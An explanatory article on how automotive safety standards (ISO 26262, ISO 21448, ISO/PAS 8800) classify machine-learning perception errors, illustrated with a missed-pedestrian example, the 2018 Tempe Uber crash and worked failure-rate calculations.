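# How automotive safety standards classify and manage machine learning errors

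## How car safety standards separate random from systematic failures

Car safety standards describe how manufacturers should develop the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles to avoid unreasonable risk to people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the three most relevant to machine learning: ISO 26262 on functional safety, ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence. Under all three, the cause of an error matters because methods that work against worn-out components do little against design flaws.

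Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking does not brake for a pedestrian at dusk. A camera, often together with a radar or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), records the scene. A perception model, a program trained on labelled examples, turns the recording into a list of objects, each with a position and a class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". A planner predicts where those objects will go and chooses a path and speed for the car, and a controller converts that choice into brake pressure. If the pedestrian never appears on the list, the planner cannot respond to them, so the car can fail to brake even when the planner and controller work correctly.

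A car may fail to respond to a pedestrian for several reasons. A memory cell in the camera's processor may have flipped. A programmer may have stored a timestamp in a variable too small to hold it, so the planner discards new detections as out of date. Or the hardware may be working and the code running as written, but the model gives a low score to dark clothing against a dark hedge. The pedestrian is in the same danger in each case, but the first calls for error-correcting memory, the second for a corrected line of code, and the third perhaps for more training data or another sensor.

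### Hazard, risk and the ASIL scale

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarises how ISO 26262 defines safety and related terms. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury to people or damage to their health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and that source must be malfunctioning behaviour, meaning either a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. Whether a risk is "unreasonable" depends on what society finds morally acceptable in the context, so the definition sets no numerical threshold.

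The harm a hazard can cause depends on the situation. Sudden full braking is far more dangerous on a motorway with a lorry close behind than in an empty car park. Engineers therefore assess each hazard together with an operational situation, and they call the pair a hazardous event. For an automated function, they also define an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the function should work. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, for example, drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, according to *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind the system. Koopman and Widen add that human operators traditionally kept a machine within its limits, whereas a driverless car has to detect for itself that it is about to leave them and respond safely.

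Engineers rate every hazardous event on three scales: severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is the extent of the injury that could result, exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could cause harm, and controllability is how well the driver or others nearby could still avert the harm. Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. An event in the worst class on all three scales is rated ASIL D, and a drop of one class on any scale generally lowers the result by one level. Events below ASIL A are rated QM, for "quality management", which means the ordinary quality process is enough.

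ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) as specifying which requirements and safety measures apply, with D the most stringent. It sets how much rigour development requires and is easily misread as a grade for the finished product. The ratings of severity, exposure and controllability that determine the ASIL also replace an explicit risk estimate. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the single letter covers both how far to reduce the risk and how dependable the means of reduction must be.

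Werling and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a lane-keeping assistant. If it turned the wheel with extreme torque, no driver could control the car, so the hazard requires an ASIL D safety mechanism. A limiter on steering torque is sufficient, and it needs no perception. With the limiter in place, the car could still drift gently out of the lane, but most drivers can correct that, so the remaining hazard is usually rated QM.

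### A number for hardware, a set of methods for software

ISO 26262 defines a random hardware failure as one that can "occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element" and that follows a probability distribution. It defines a systematic failure as one with a deterministic link to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or similar factors. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes both definitions but uses "error" where the standard has "failure".

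Random failures include a cracked solder joint, a shorted capacitor or a bit flipped by radiation. Nobody can predict which car will have one or when, but the rate across a large population of parts is fairly steady, so engineers can look it up. In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* works through the example of a warning lamp. It takes the failure rates of resistors, capacitors and bulbs from historical component data and combines them in a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures together cause a large one.

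Standards can set numerical targets for random hardware failures. The main one is the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), which *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) describes as the average probability of failure per hour over the item's operational lifetime. Its unit is the FIT ("failures in time"), one failure in a billion hours. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the permissible values as 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ failures per hour) for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the same figures, adds 10⁻⁶ for ASIL A, and puts aviation's strictest level at 10⁻⁹, ten times tighter than ASIL D.

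The ASIL D target limits failures to 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT (failures per billion hours). At a constant rate λ, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt for small values. *In Compliance Magazine* assumes a useful life of 9,500 hours for a car, which gives λt = 10⁻⁸ × 9,500 ≈ 0.000095. At that rate, about one car in 10,500 would have a failure during its life for each top-level ASIL D safety requirement. Designers divide the 10 FIT among the hardware parts. If the control unit takes 3 FIT, as in an example from *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, an ASIL D function has 7 FIT left for its other hardware.

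A low total rate is not sufficient by itself, because ISO 26262 also has metrics for the hardware architecture. A single-point fault is one that no safety mechanism covers and that leads directly to the violation of a safety goal. The single-point fault metric expresses how much of the hardware's failure rate the design keeps from doing so:

SPFM = 1 − (rate of single-point and residual faults) / (total failure rate of the safety-related hardware)

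Residual faults are the portion of faults that a safety mechanism fails to catch. Practitioners commonly quote 99% coverage as the ASIL D target, although the table that sets it is in the paid text of Part 5 of the standard. If safety-related parts fail at 1,000 FIT in total, 99% coverage leaves at most 10 FIT uncovered. A companion metric deals with latent faults, which go unnoticed and do no harm alone. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, gives the example of a failed detection circuit. Even for hardware, many of the detailed analyses become very burdensome or impossible in automated vehicles because their computers are so much more powerful than traditional controllers, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*.

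Software has no equivalent of these targets. Code does not wear out, and a bug takes effect whenever the program reaches it in the relevant state. A second copy on another processor will fail in the same way at the same time, which is why Microchip warns that basic redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures. ISO 26262 covers both random and systematic causes of hardware failures, but only systematic causes of software failures.

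Part 6 of the standard contains tables that rate development methods for each ASIL. A method is marked "++" if ISO highly recommends it, "+" if ISO recommends it, and "o" if ISO makes no recommendation for or against it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces the table on error handling, which gives graceful degradation (keeping the important functions alive when something fails) a "++" at ASIL C. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy also gets a "++". A software team bases its safety argument on the methods it applied and the records it kept, and does not report a rate of failures per hour.

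*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defends the asymmetry. It argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and would not uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. The second point is stronger, because a count of failures does not reveal their cause, whatever the technology. The first applies less well to a perception model, since engineers can at least count its misses on a test set.

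### What the first edition left out

ISO (2011) excluded "the nominal performance of E/E [electrical and electronic] systems" from the scope of the first edition. Nominal performance is how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. ISO noted that some systems, such as brakes and adaptive cruise control, might have their own performance standards. The exclusion made sense when functions were fairly simple and the main worry was that the electronics would corrupt them, but it left out much of the danger from a system that has to interpret a street.

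Part of the problem lies in the specification. ISO 26262 starts from a description of what the system should do and deals with departures from it. Werling and colleagues give the example of a description that does not require the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface. Driving fast into a pothole is then not a malfunction, so nobody derives a safety requirement or builds a mechanism for it. Koopman and Widen describe the underlying assumption as the belief that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

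Even with a complete specification, the technology would still have limits. Werling and colleagues imagine a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with a longitudinal error of at most 1 m. No current perception system meets that requirement with probability 1. Intensive testing will always find violations, and although engineers can reduce them, a new combination of conditions may cause another. Yet the working principle of ISO 26262, as Werling and colleagues describe it, is to resolve every identified error. The standard covers random hardware failures, but otherwise offers little help with a component that will still fail occasionally even when it has been developed properly.

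The gap was tolerable for driver assistance because a driver can correct a lane-keeping assistant that drifts out of its lane. Its makers might accept, for example, one failure every 1,000 hours and demonstrate that rate in field tests. At Level 3 on the scale of the engineering association SAE, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), the driver is allowed to look away. The fallback is then so limited that safety depends mostly on the sensors and the perception model. Koopman and Widen observe that even the ASIL procedure is awkward to apply to an uncrewed vehicle, because one of its three ratings is controllability.

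ISO introduced a new class of cause, the functional insufficiency. This is either an insufficiency of specification (a missing, incomplete or wrong requirement) or a performance insufficiency (a technical limit of a sensor, algorithm or model). It leads to hazardous behaviour when particular conditions, called triggering conditions, activate it. A model that overlooks dark clothing at dusk, for example, has a performance insufficiency.

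A machine learning error is systematic in the broad sense of the word, because it has a repeatable cause, returns when the conditions return, and can be removed only by changing the model, the data or the sensors. The definitions in ISO 26262 also leave room for this reading. According to the notes in *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a list by the safety-analysis software maker Ansys, an element fails when it cannot perform a function "as required". This is a stronger test than "as specified", so an incorrect specification can cause a failure. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) likewise treats the functional insufficiencies of components as within the scope of both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but finds that ISO 26262 covers those of AI components inadequately.

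Separating functional insufficiencies from faults is partly a choice about how to organise the work. According to Werling and colleagues, the introduction to ISO 21448 explains that the framework is separate because functional insufficiencies need different measures from faults. They accept that the measures differ, but object that much of the development work is the same in both cases and that engineers must spend effort keeping two sets of documents consistent. The standards nevertheless keep functional insufficiencies apart from random hardware failures and from classic systematic faults, such as an overflowing timestamp.

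### The standards and their status at the end of 2026

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2011), the first part of ISO 26262, was published on 14 November 2011. The first edition adapted IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition extended it to trucks, buses and motorcycles in December 2018. ISO addressed functional insufficiencies in 2019 with ISO/PAS 21448, a Publicly Available Specification, which is more provisional than a full standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) replaced that specification in June 2022. It covers functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, from emergency braking to fully automated driving. It excludes cybersecurity threats, faults covered by ISO 26262, and well-established systems such as airbags.

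ISO/PAS 8800 followed on 13 December 2024. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving systems, was still a draft at that time and is dated 2025. An annex to ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems.

All three main documents are under revision or due for it. ISO marked the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 for revision on 14 October 2025 and has registered a project for a second edition. That project is at an early stage, and its scope in ISO's French catalogue entry, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, repeats the 2022 text. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, fourteen months after publishing it. It has abandoned two preliminary successor projects, 8800-1 and 8800-2, so the form of the next version is uncertain.

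The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened ballots on the drafts of Part 5 (hardware), Part 8 (supporting processes) and Part 10 (the guideline), which run into January 2027. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post from the consultancy UL, predicted publication no earlier than 2027, consistent with these dates, and updates for artificial intelligence. The drafts of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* still exclude nominal performance.

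### Which standard applies to which error

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), lists three sources of risk in AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. According to its introduction, engineers deal with an AI system's malfunctioning behaviour by tailoring or extending ISO 26262, and with functional insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. ISO 26262 therefore applies to a flipped bit in the processor that runs the perception model and to an overflow in the surrounding code, while ISO 21448 applies to the model's failure to detect someone in a dark coat.

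ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. This unit falls outside ISO 21448 because it does not need information about the street.

Some sensor faults are easier to classify than others. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies a loss of sensitivity in a light detector as a random hardware failure and a firmware crash as a systematic fault, both under ISO 26262. Fog that scatters a lidar beam falls under ISO 21448 because the sensor is intact but limited in that weather. A cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both standards, and a calibration that drifts with age may fall under either, depending on the safety analysis.

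The division also assumes that engineers have already analysed the hazards and risks of the whole vehicle, which ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard. Werling and colleagues point out that this creates a difficulty at Level 3, because ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates for the AI component, while ISO 21448 is vague about how to do this.

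## Sorting a perception error into its class

An engineer who finds a missed pedestrian in a test log has to work out the cause before choosing a standard or a remedy. Suppose the log shows a woman stepping onto the road at night while the car carries on without braking. At least six causes could contribute to that result:

- A bit may have flipped in the memory of the processor that runs the perception model.
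- The image pre-processing, the code that prepares each picture for the model, may have overflowed a variable.
- The training data may have contained too few people in dark clothing at night.
- The developers may have written no requirement for people who cross away from a crosswalk.
- The driver, whose job was to supervise the car, may have stopped watching.
- Somebody may have put up a pattern to fool the camera.

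### Six questions

The engineer can separate these causes by asking first about people, then about parts and code, and finally about the requirements and the model.

| Question | Cause in the example | Class | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone try to deceive or break into the system? | Pattern placed to fool the camera | Attack | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Did someone misuse the function in a way its maker could foresee? | Driver stopped watching | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 |
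| Did a physical part fail unpredictably? | Flipped memory bit | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
| Did the code depart from its design? | Overflow in image pre-processing | Classic systematic fault | ISO 26262 |
| Did the requirements omit the situation or get it wrong? | No requirement for people outside crosswalks | Insufficiency of specification | ISO 21448 |
| Did the model fall short although everything else was in order? | Dark clothing scarce in the training data | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448, extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |

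Attacks come first because ISO 21448 does not cover them. It refers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The exclusion depends on intent, though, and an attack may exploit the same weakness in the model that causes accidental errors. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) puts adversarial stickers in the same category as dust, raindrops and squashed insects on the lens, because all of them expose a lack of robustness. If a printed jacket accidentally confused the camera in the same way, the error would fall under ISO 21448.

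ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. One of ISO's examples of a foreseeable problem is a driver whose attention wanders while using a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed under the driver's constant supervision. The driver's inattention explains why nobody corrected the miss but not why the model missed the woman, so the engineer records the misuse and continues with the remaining questions.

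The engineer can check for a hardware failure by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same software on another computer. If the model now detects the woman, a transient fault such as a flipped bit becomes more likely, although some timing bugs also disappear on replay. If the model misses her again, the engineer can compare the pre-processed image with the one the design specifies. If the image is corrupted, the code is the likely cause. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) likewise leaves hardware and software faults in the platform that runs the model to ISO 26262 and similar standards.

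If the image is intact, the remaining possible causes are the requirements and the model. To distinguish between them, the engineer needs to know what the developers required the system to do, which is often harder to establish than whether a part broke.

### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 connects a functional insufficiency to an injury through a chain of causes. *STEAM & MoSAFE* explains this chain with examples from automated braking. The case of the woman in dark clothing fits the chain as follows.

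The triggering condition is the combination of circumstances that activates a performance insufficiency. Here the circumstances are the woman, her dark coat and the poor light, and the insufficiency is a detection rate that is too low for dark clothing at night. The model then produces a false negative, meaning it fails to report an object that is there. Up to this point, the problem lies inside one element of the system.

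Hazardous behaviour concerns the whole vehicle, and in this case the car does not brake when it should. This becomes a hazardous event if it happens in conditions where it can cause harm, such as when the woman is in the car's path. Harm follows if the car hits her, but she may jump back or the driver may brake in time.

An inattentive driver usually affects the last part of this chain by making the hazardous event harder to control. Misuse can also start the chain, as in ISO's example of mode confusion, where a driver thinks a function is active when it is off. This can be dangerous even when the perception model works correctly.

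An insufficiency of specification can exist at the vehicle level or the element level. For example, developers may specify too little braking for a situation, which is a vehicle-level mistake, or give the object detector too short a range for the roads in the ODD, which is an element-level mistake. ISO places performance insufficiencies only in the implementation of the elements.

### Where the insufficiency comes from

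The ISO 21448 chain begins with an existing insufficiency. For a trained model, the engineer also needs to know what caused the insufficiency, since collecting more images will not help if the problem is the network's architecture. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore proposes a causal model of the sources of functional insufficiencies in AI systems, and uses it to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk.

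Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and the classification of errors by safety impact. The free preview shows only these headings, so public accounts of the content are secondary sources. In UL's example, a training set lacks a type of animal because the set's specification was incomplete. The triggering condition is the appearance of such an animal on the road, and the model may miss or misclassify the animal.

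Burton published a more detailed causal model while ISO/PAS 8800 was in preparation and recommended that the new standard refer to a model of this kind. He starts from a standard account of dependability, in which a fault puts a system into an erroneous state and the erroneous state can lead to a failure. For machine learning, the steps are:

1. A cause, such as a gap in the training data or an unsuitable architecture, creates an insufficiency in the model.
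2. An input with the triggering condition exposes the insufficiency.
3. The model produces an erroneous output.
4. Post-processing, such as a plausibility check or a comparison with another sensor, fails to compensate for the error.
5. The machine learning system can then cause an unsafe action.

A safety-related failure therefore requires both a wrong output and inadequate compensation for it. If the camera model misses the woman and a radar check adds her to the object list in time, the model has made an error, but the machine learning system has not failed.

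Burton applies the model to a pedestrian detector, where the same visible error can have different causes and need different remedies. A false negative, or missed pedestrian, may result from poor generalisation, which means that what the detector learned does not carry over to new cases. The underlying cause may be an incomplete specification, and one remedy is a balanced training set. Another false negative may result from a lack of robustness, which means that a small change in the image changes the output. Training on deliberately disturbed images addresses this. False positives, where the detector reports a pedestrian who is not there, can come from accidental correlations in the training data.

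Sämann and colleagues trace causes back in a similar way and divide them into two groups. Inherited reasons come from the principles of current AI technology, which the engineers accept as given. Acquired reasons come from development decisions, including how the ODD and data are specified and how the network is designed, trained and post-processed. This division helps a manufacturer identify what the project can still change, but it also means that some weaknesses will remain even if every development decision is good.

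Sämann and colleagues also explain why engineers need to consider an error's effect as well as its cause. An error is a measurable malfunction of the network, such as a wrong position or a missed object, whereas a failure is a malfunction of the whole driving system. Missing a pedestrian far from the road may not affect the car's path, but the same type of error directly ahead can be fatal.

### When errors persist

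*STEAM & MoSAFE* argues that the basic ISO 21448 chain doesn't account for time in enough detail. Its SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) replaces the single error with an error sequence. If a camera misses an obstacle in one image and detects it in the next, slightly harder braking can make up for the delay. If the misses continue, the car may no longer have enough room to stop.

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and processes ten images a second, so it covers about 1.4 m between images. If it can brake at 7 m/s², it needs about 13.8 m to stop. If a pedestrian first comes into the camera's view at 40 m, the car can miss her in at most 18 consecutive images and still stop before reaching her, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

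STEAM calls a specification of the dangerous sequences a hazardous error pattern. For the obstacle detector, the pattern could be a maximum total time without detection during the approach, whether that time is continuous or split into several gaps. STEAM treats vehicle behaviour similarly. Braking slightly too gently, for example, is harmless if the car still stops well short of the obstacle. A companion method, MoSAFE, works backwards from dangerous vehicle behaviour to the error patterns that could produce it.

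The definition of an error also changes from perception to prediction to planning. Engineers can compare a detected position with the true position, but a prediction has no single correct answer because a pedestrian may walk on, stop or turn back. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives the example of a prediction error that leaves out a plausible turn by another vehicle. For planning, engineers have to judge the chosen action by its quality or by how far it departs from a desired driving policy.

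STEAM also sorts a scenario's conditions by whether they affect the system's input and whether they affect the harm that follows from hazardous behaviour. An obstacle's presence affects both. Its colour affects only the camera image, and road friction affects only the harm from failing to brake. Only conditions that affect the input can be triggering conditions. An engineer assessing the severity of a missed obstacle can therefore ignore its colour, but has to consider it when looking for the cause.

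### Why an insufficiency is still systematic

ISO 21448 accepts in its introduction that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 might suggest otherwise, because it lists output insufficiencies separately from systematic errors.

Missing the dark coat is a systematic error in the broad sense, because its cause is repeatable. Sämann and colleagues call the insufficiencies of neural networks "systematic and latent weaknesses". They are latent because nobody notices them until particular data trigger them.

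In practice, a perception error differs from an overflow in how engineers can repair it. A programmer can find the line that overflows, correct it and test the correction. Sämann and colleagues point out that engineers cannot rigorously explain which features of the input led a neural network to a decision. Retraining the model on more examples of dark coats may improve its results, but engineers may still be unable to identify a specific defect or prove that they have removed it.

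*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* disagrees that machine learning errors are purely systematic. It argues that the models are stochastic by nature, so random errors affect them too. It takes its definition of random error from measurement, where repeated measurements of the same quantity give different values. Training fits this definition because random starting values can lead to different models, but a trained model with fixed weights does not, since it will normally give the same output for the same image. Chance also determines which images a car encounters on the road, so a repeatable error can have a failure rate without being a random hardware failure.

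### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own experimental driving system and employed an operator to supervise it. The main account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

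The woman was pushing a bicycle across a road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle, by radar | No path |
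| 5.2 | 72 | Other, by lidar | Static |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Static and partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around |
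| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | System sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The wrong labels mattered because the system predicted an object's movement from its recent positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It gave no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as static. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman walking across the road as a new object.

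The developers had also not accounted for jaywalking, so the system did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from the woman's movement, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the pedestrian within its own braking limits. Uber had limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of change to 5 m/s³. Those limits imply a stopping distance of roughly 40 m from 70 km/h, and the car was about 22 m away. The system suppressed braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards, it did not brake hard because its design allowed maximum braking only to prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. The small drop in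 speed before impact came from an earlier plan to slow for a right turn.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensor performance, so the results probably overstate how well the braking would have worked.

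### Assigning the causes

ISO 21448 applies to series production vehicles, and ISO published its provisional version only in 2019, so Uber was not following it. The standard's classes are still useful for analyzing the crash.

The missing provision for jaywalkers in Uber's software requirements was a foreseeable insufficiency of specification. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and operator training covered such encounters.

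The failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian was most likely a performance insufficiency. The bicycle, the darkness and her position on the road are plausible triggering conditions, although one crash is not enough to separate their effects. STEAM helps here because the changes from one label to another did more damage than any single label. Each change erased the positions that showed her moving towards the car's lane.

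The design called for discarding those positions, so this was another insufficiency of specification. If the design had required the software to keep them and a programmer had deleted them by mistake, the same behaviour would have been a classic systematic fault. Uber also delayed the braking intentionally, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable, but found that the rule against braking to reduce the severity of a crash increased the risk. Switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it was also an insufficiency of specification, at the vehicle level.

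The operator's inattention was foreseeable misuse. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, but noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency. A design that depends on constant human attention has its own insufficiency of specification, so blaming the operator does not determine how the design should be classified.

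Other contributing factors do not fit any of the six classes. The NTSB criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its safety culture. For example, supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras pointed at the operators. These failings help explain why the technical problems and the inattention persisted, but they concern safety management rather than the causal chain of a single error.

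There is no sign of a random hardware failure. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, but this is limited evidence because it could report only faults it detected. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later ran the crash data through software from September 2018 and reported that it correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This adds some support, since the recorded sensor data were evidently good enough for different software to recognise her. However, the result came from Uber, and because the newer software contained many changes, the simulation does not show how much each one contributed.

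### Fault or insufficiency?

Most of these assignments depend on knowing what the designers intended. Engineers can check conventional software against its specification, but machine learning developers use training data in place of a detailed specification. Burton considers a complete list of correct outputs infeasible for all but the most trivial applications.

The class of an error can therefore depend on the wording of the requirement, even when the model and the danger to the pedestrian are the same. If the model is required to detect every pedestrian within 50 m, each miss violates the requirement. The miss then looks like a matter for ISO 26262, under the broad definition of a failure as the inability to perform a function "as required". If the requirement is a detection rate of 99%, a single miss does not violate it.

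The line between the two kinds of insufficiency is just as difficult. A shortage of dark clothing in the training data counts as a performance insufficiency in the table of six causes. Yet UL describes an animal missing from the data as evidence of an insufficiency of specification. The history of the dataset can help to decide:

- If nobody asked for images of dark clothing, the data specification was insufficient.
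- If the specification asked for them and the data team failed to supply them, somebody made a process error, which is closer to a classic systematic fault.
- If the team supplied them and the model still performs badly, the model has a performance insufficiency.

In practice, the developer classifies the error first because it writes the requirements and the safety analysis, though an independent assessor may disagree. The classification can affect whether the developer has to fix the error. Werling and colleagues describe the working principle of ISO 26262 as resolving every identified error, while ISO 21448 allows some residual risk from insufficiencies if it is acceptable. A developer therefore has a reason to call an error an insufficiency if it is hard to fix.

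The label given to a perception error affects which evidence the assessor sees, so leaving it open until after a failure gives the developer too much freedom. There is still good reason not to spend too long on it. ISO notes that eliciting requirements can include aspects of both standards, and under either one the developer has to show that no unreasonable risk remains.

Written criteria reduce that freedom. Burton suggests refining an instruction such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" to define who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of concealment the model must detect them, and how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate. If the developer and assessor agree on these criteria before testing, they can check a missed detection against them. A dangerous case that the criteria do not cover is then an insufficiency of specification, even if the model could also have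 performed better.

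## Why a repeatable error still has a failure rate

Agreed criteria often include a rate, such as a requirement to detect 99% of pedestrians within 50 m. A rate looks odd for a model with fixed weights, because it will normally give the same answer every time it processes the same image.

Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, agree that if an ordinary program fails on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. In their view, "systematic" describes only this link between fault and failure. When the program will fail in use is still uncertain, because nobody can predict every future input and nobody knows which untried inputs would cause a failure.

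*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes uncertainty about which inputs cause failures as epistemic (due to a lack of knowledge) and uncertainty about which inputs will arrive as aleatory (due to chance). Even after testing reveals that a model has trouble with dark coats, it is still uncertain when a car will next meet someone wearing one. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the same probabilistic measures suit systematic and random faults, although the models used to estimate those measures generally differ.

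IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO adapted for cars, reflects some of this reasoning. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends probabilistic testing for software, most strongly at its highest integrity level, though it states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The usual alternative is to rely on the development process, as ISO 26262 does with its method tables. Littlewood and Strigini found no evidence that following the recommended practices delivers the corresponding level of reliability.

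### The operational profile

To calculate a failure rate, engineers need to know how often each kind of input occurs and whether the system fails on it. The first part is the operational profile. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) traces the idea to the software engineer John Musa, who defined the profile as a program's "run types" together with their probabilities. For a pedestrian detector, a run type could be an adult crossing in daylight or a child stepping out from behind a van. The probability of failure is then

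P(failure) = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where P(x) is the probability of encounter x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails in that encounter and 0 if it does not. For a broad type that contains both easy and hard cases, F(x) is the fraction in which the system fails. With a fixed model, the chance element lies in P(x).

A failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the profile. The same detector can have a low rate in a sunny city and a higher one in a northern town in November, where people wear dark coats and walk home after sunset. For this reason, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* accepts operating hours as evidence only if the software, the environment and the distribution of inputs stay exactly the same throughout. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the UK nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one that has to demonstrate its reliability from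 scratch. Under that rule, a perception model's earlier operating hours would no longer count as evidence once it was retrained.

Burton points out that nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs in an ODD as complex as a public road, so every measured rate is an approximation. The simplest measurement, failures divided by test samples, also gives each sample equal weight. A test set of mostly rare, difficult scenes will overstate the rate on the road, and one recorded on summer afternoons will probably understate it.

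### Ten chances to see one pedestrian

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames (single images), and the car can still brake in time if it detects her in any one of ten frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing her in all ten would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is so low that it would never happen in any fleet.

Suppose that 0.5% of encounters contain a triggering condition, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, and that the detector misses 98% of frames in those encounters. It can have the same 1% average miss rate if it misses about 0.51% of frames in the other encounters.

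| | Ordinary encounters | Triggering encounters | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 99.5% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Frames missed | 0.51% | 98% | 1% |
| Encounters with all ten frames missed | Practically none | 82% | 0.41% |

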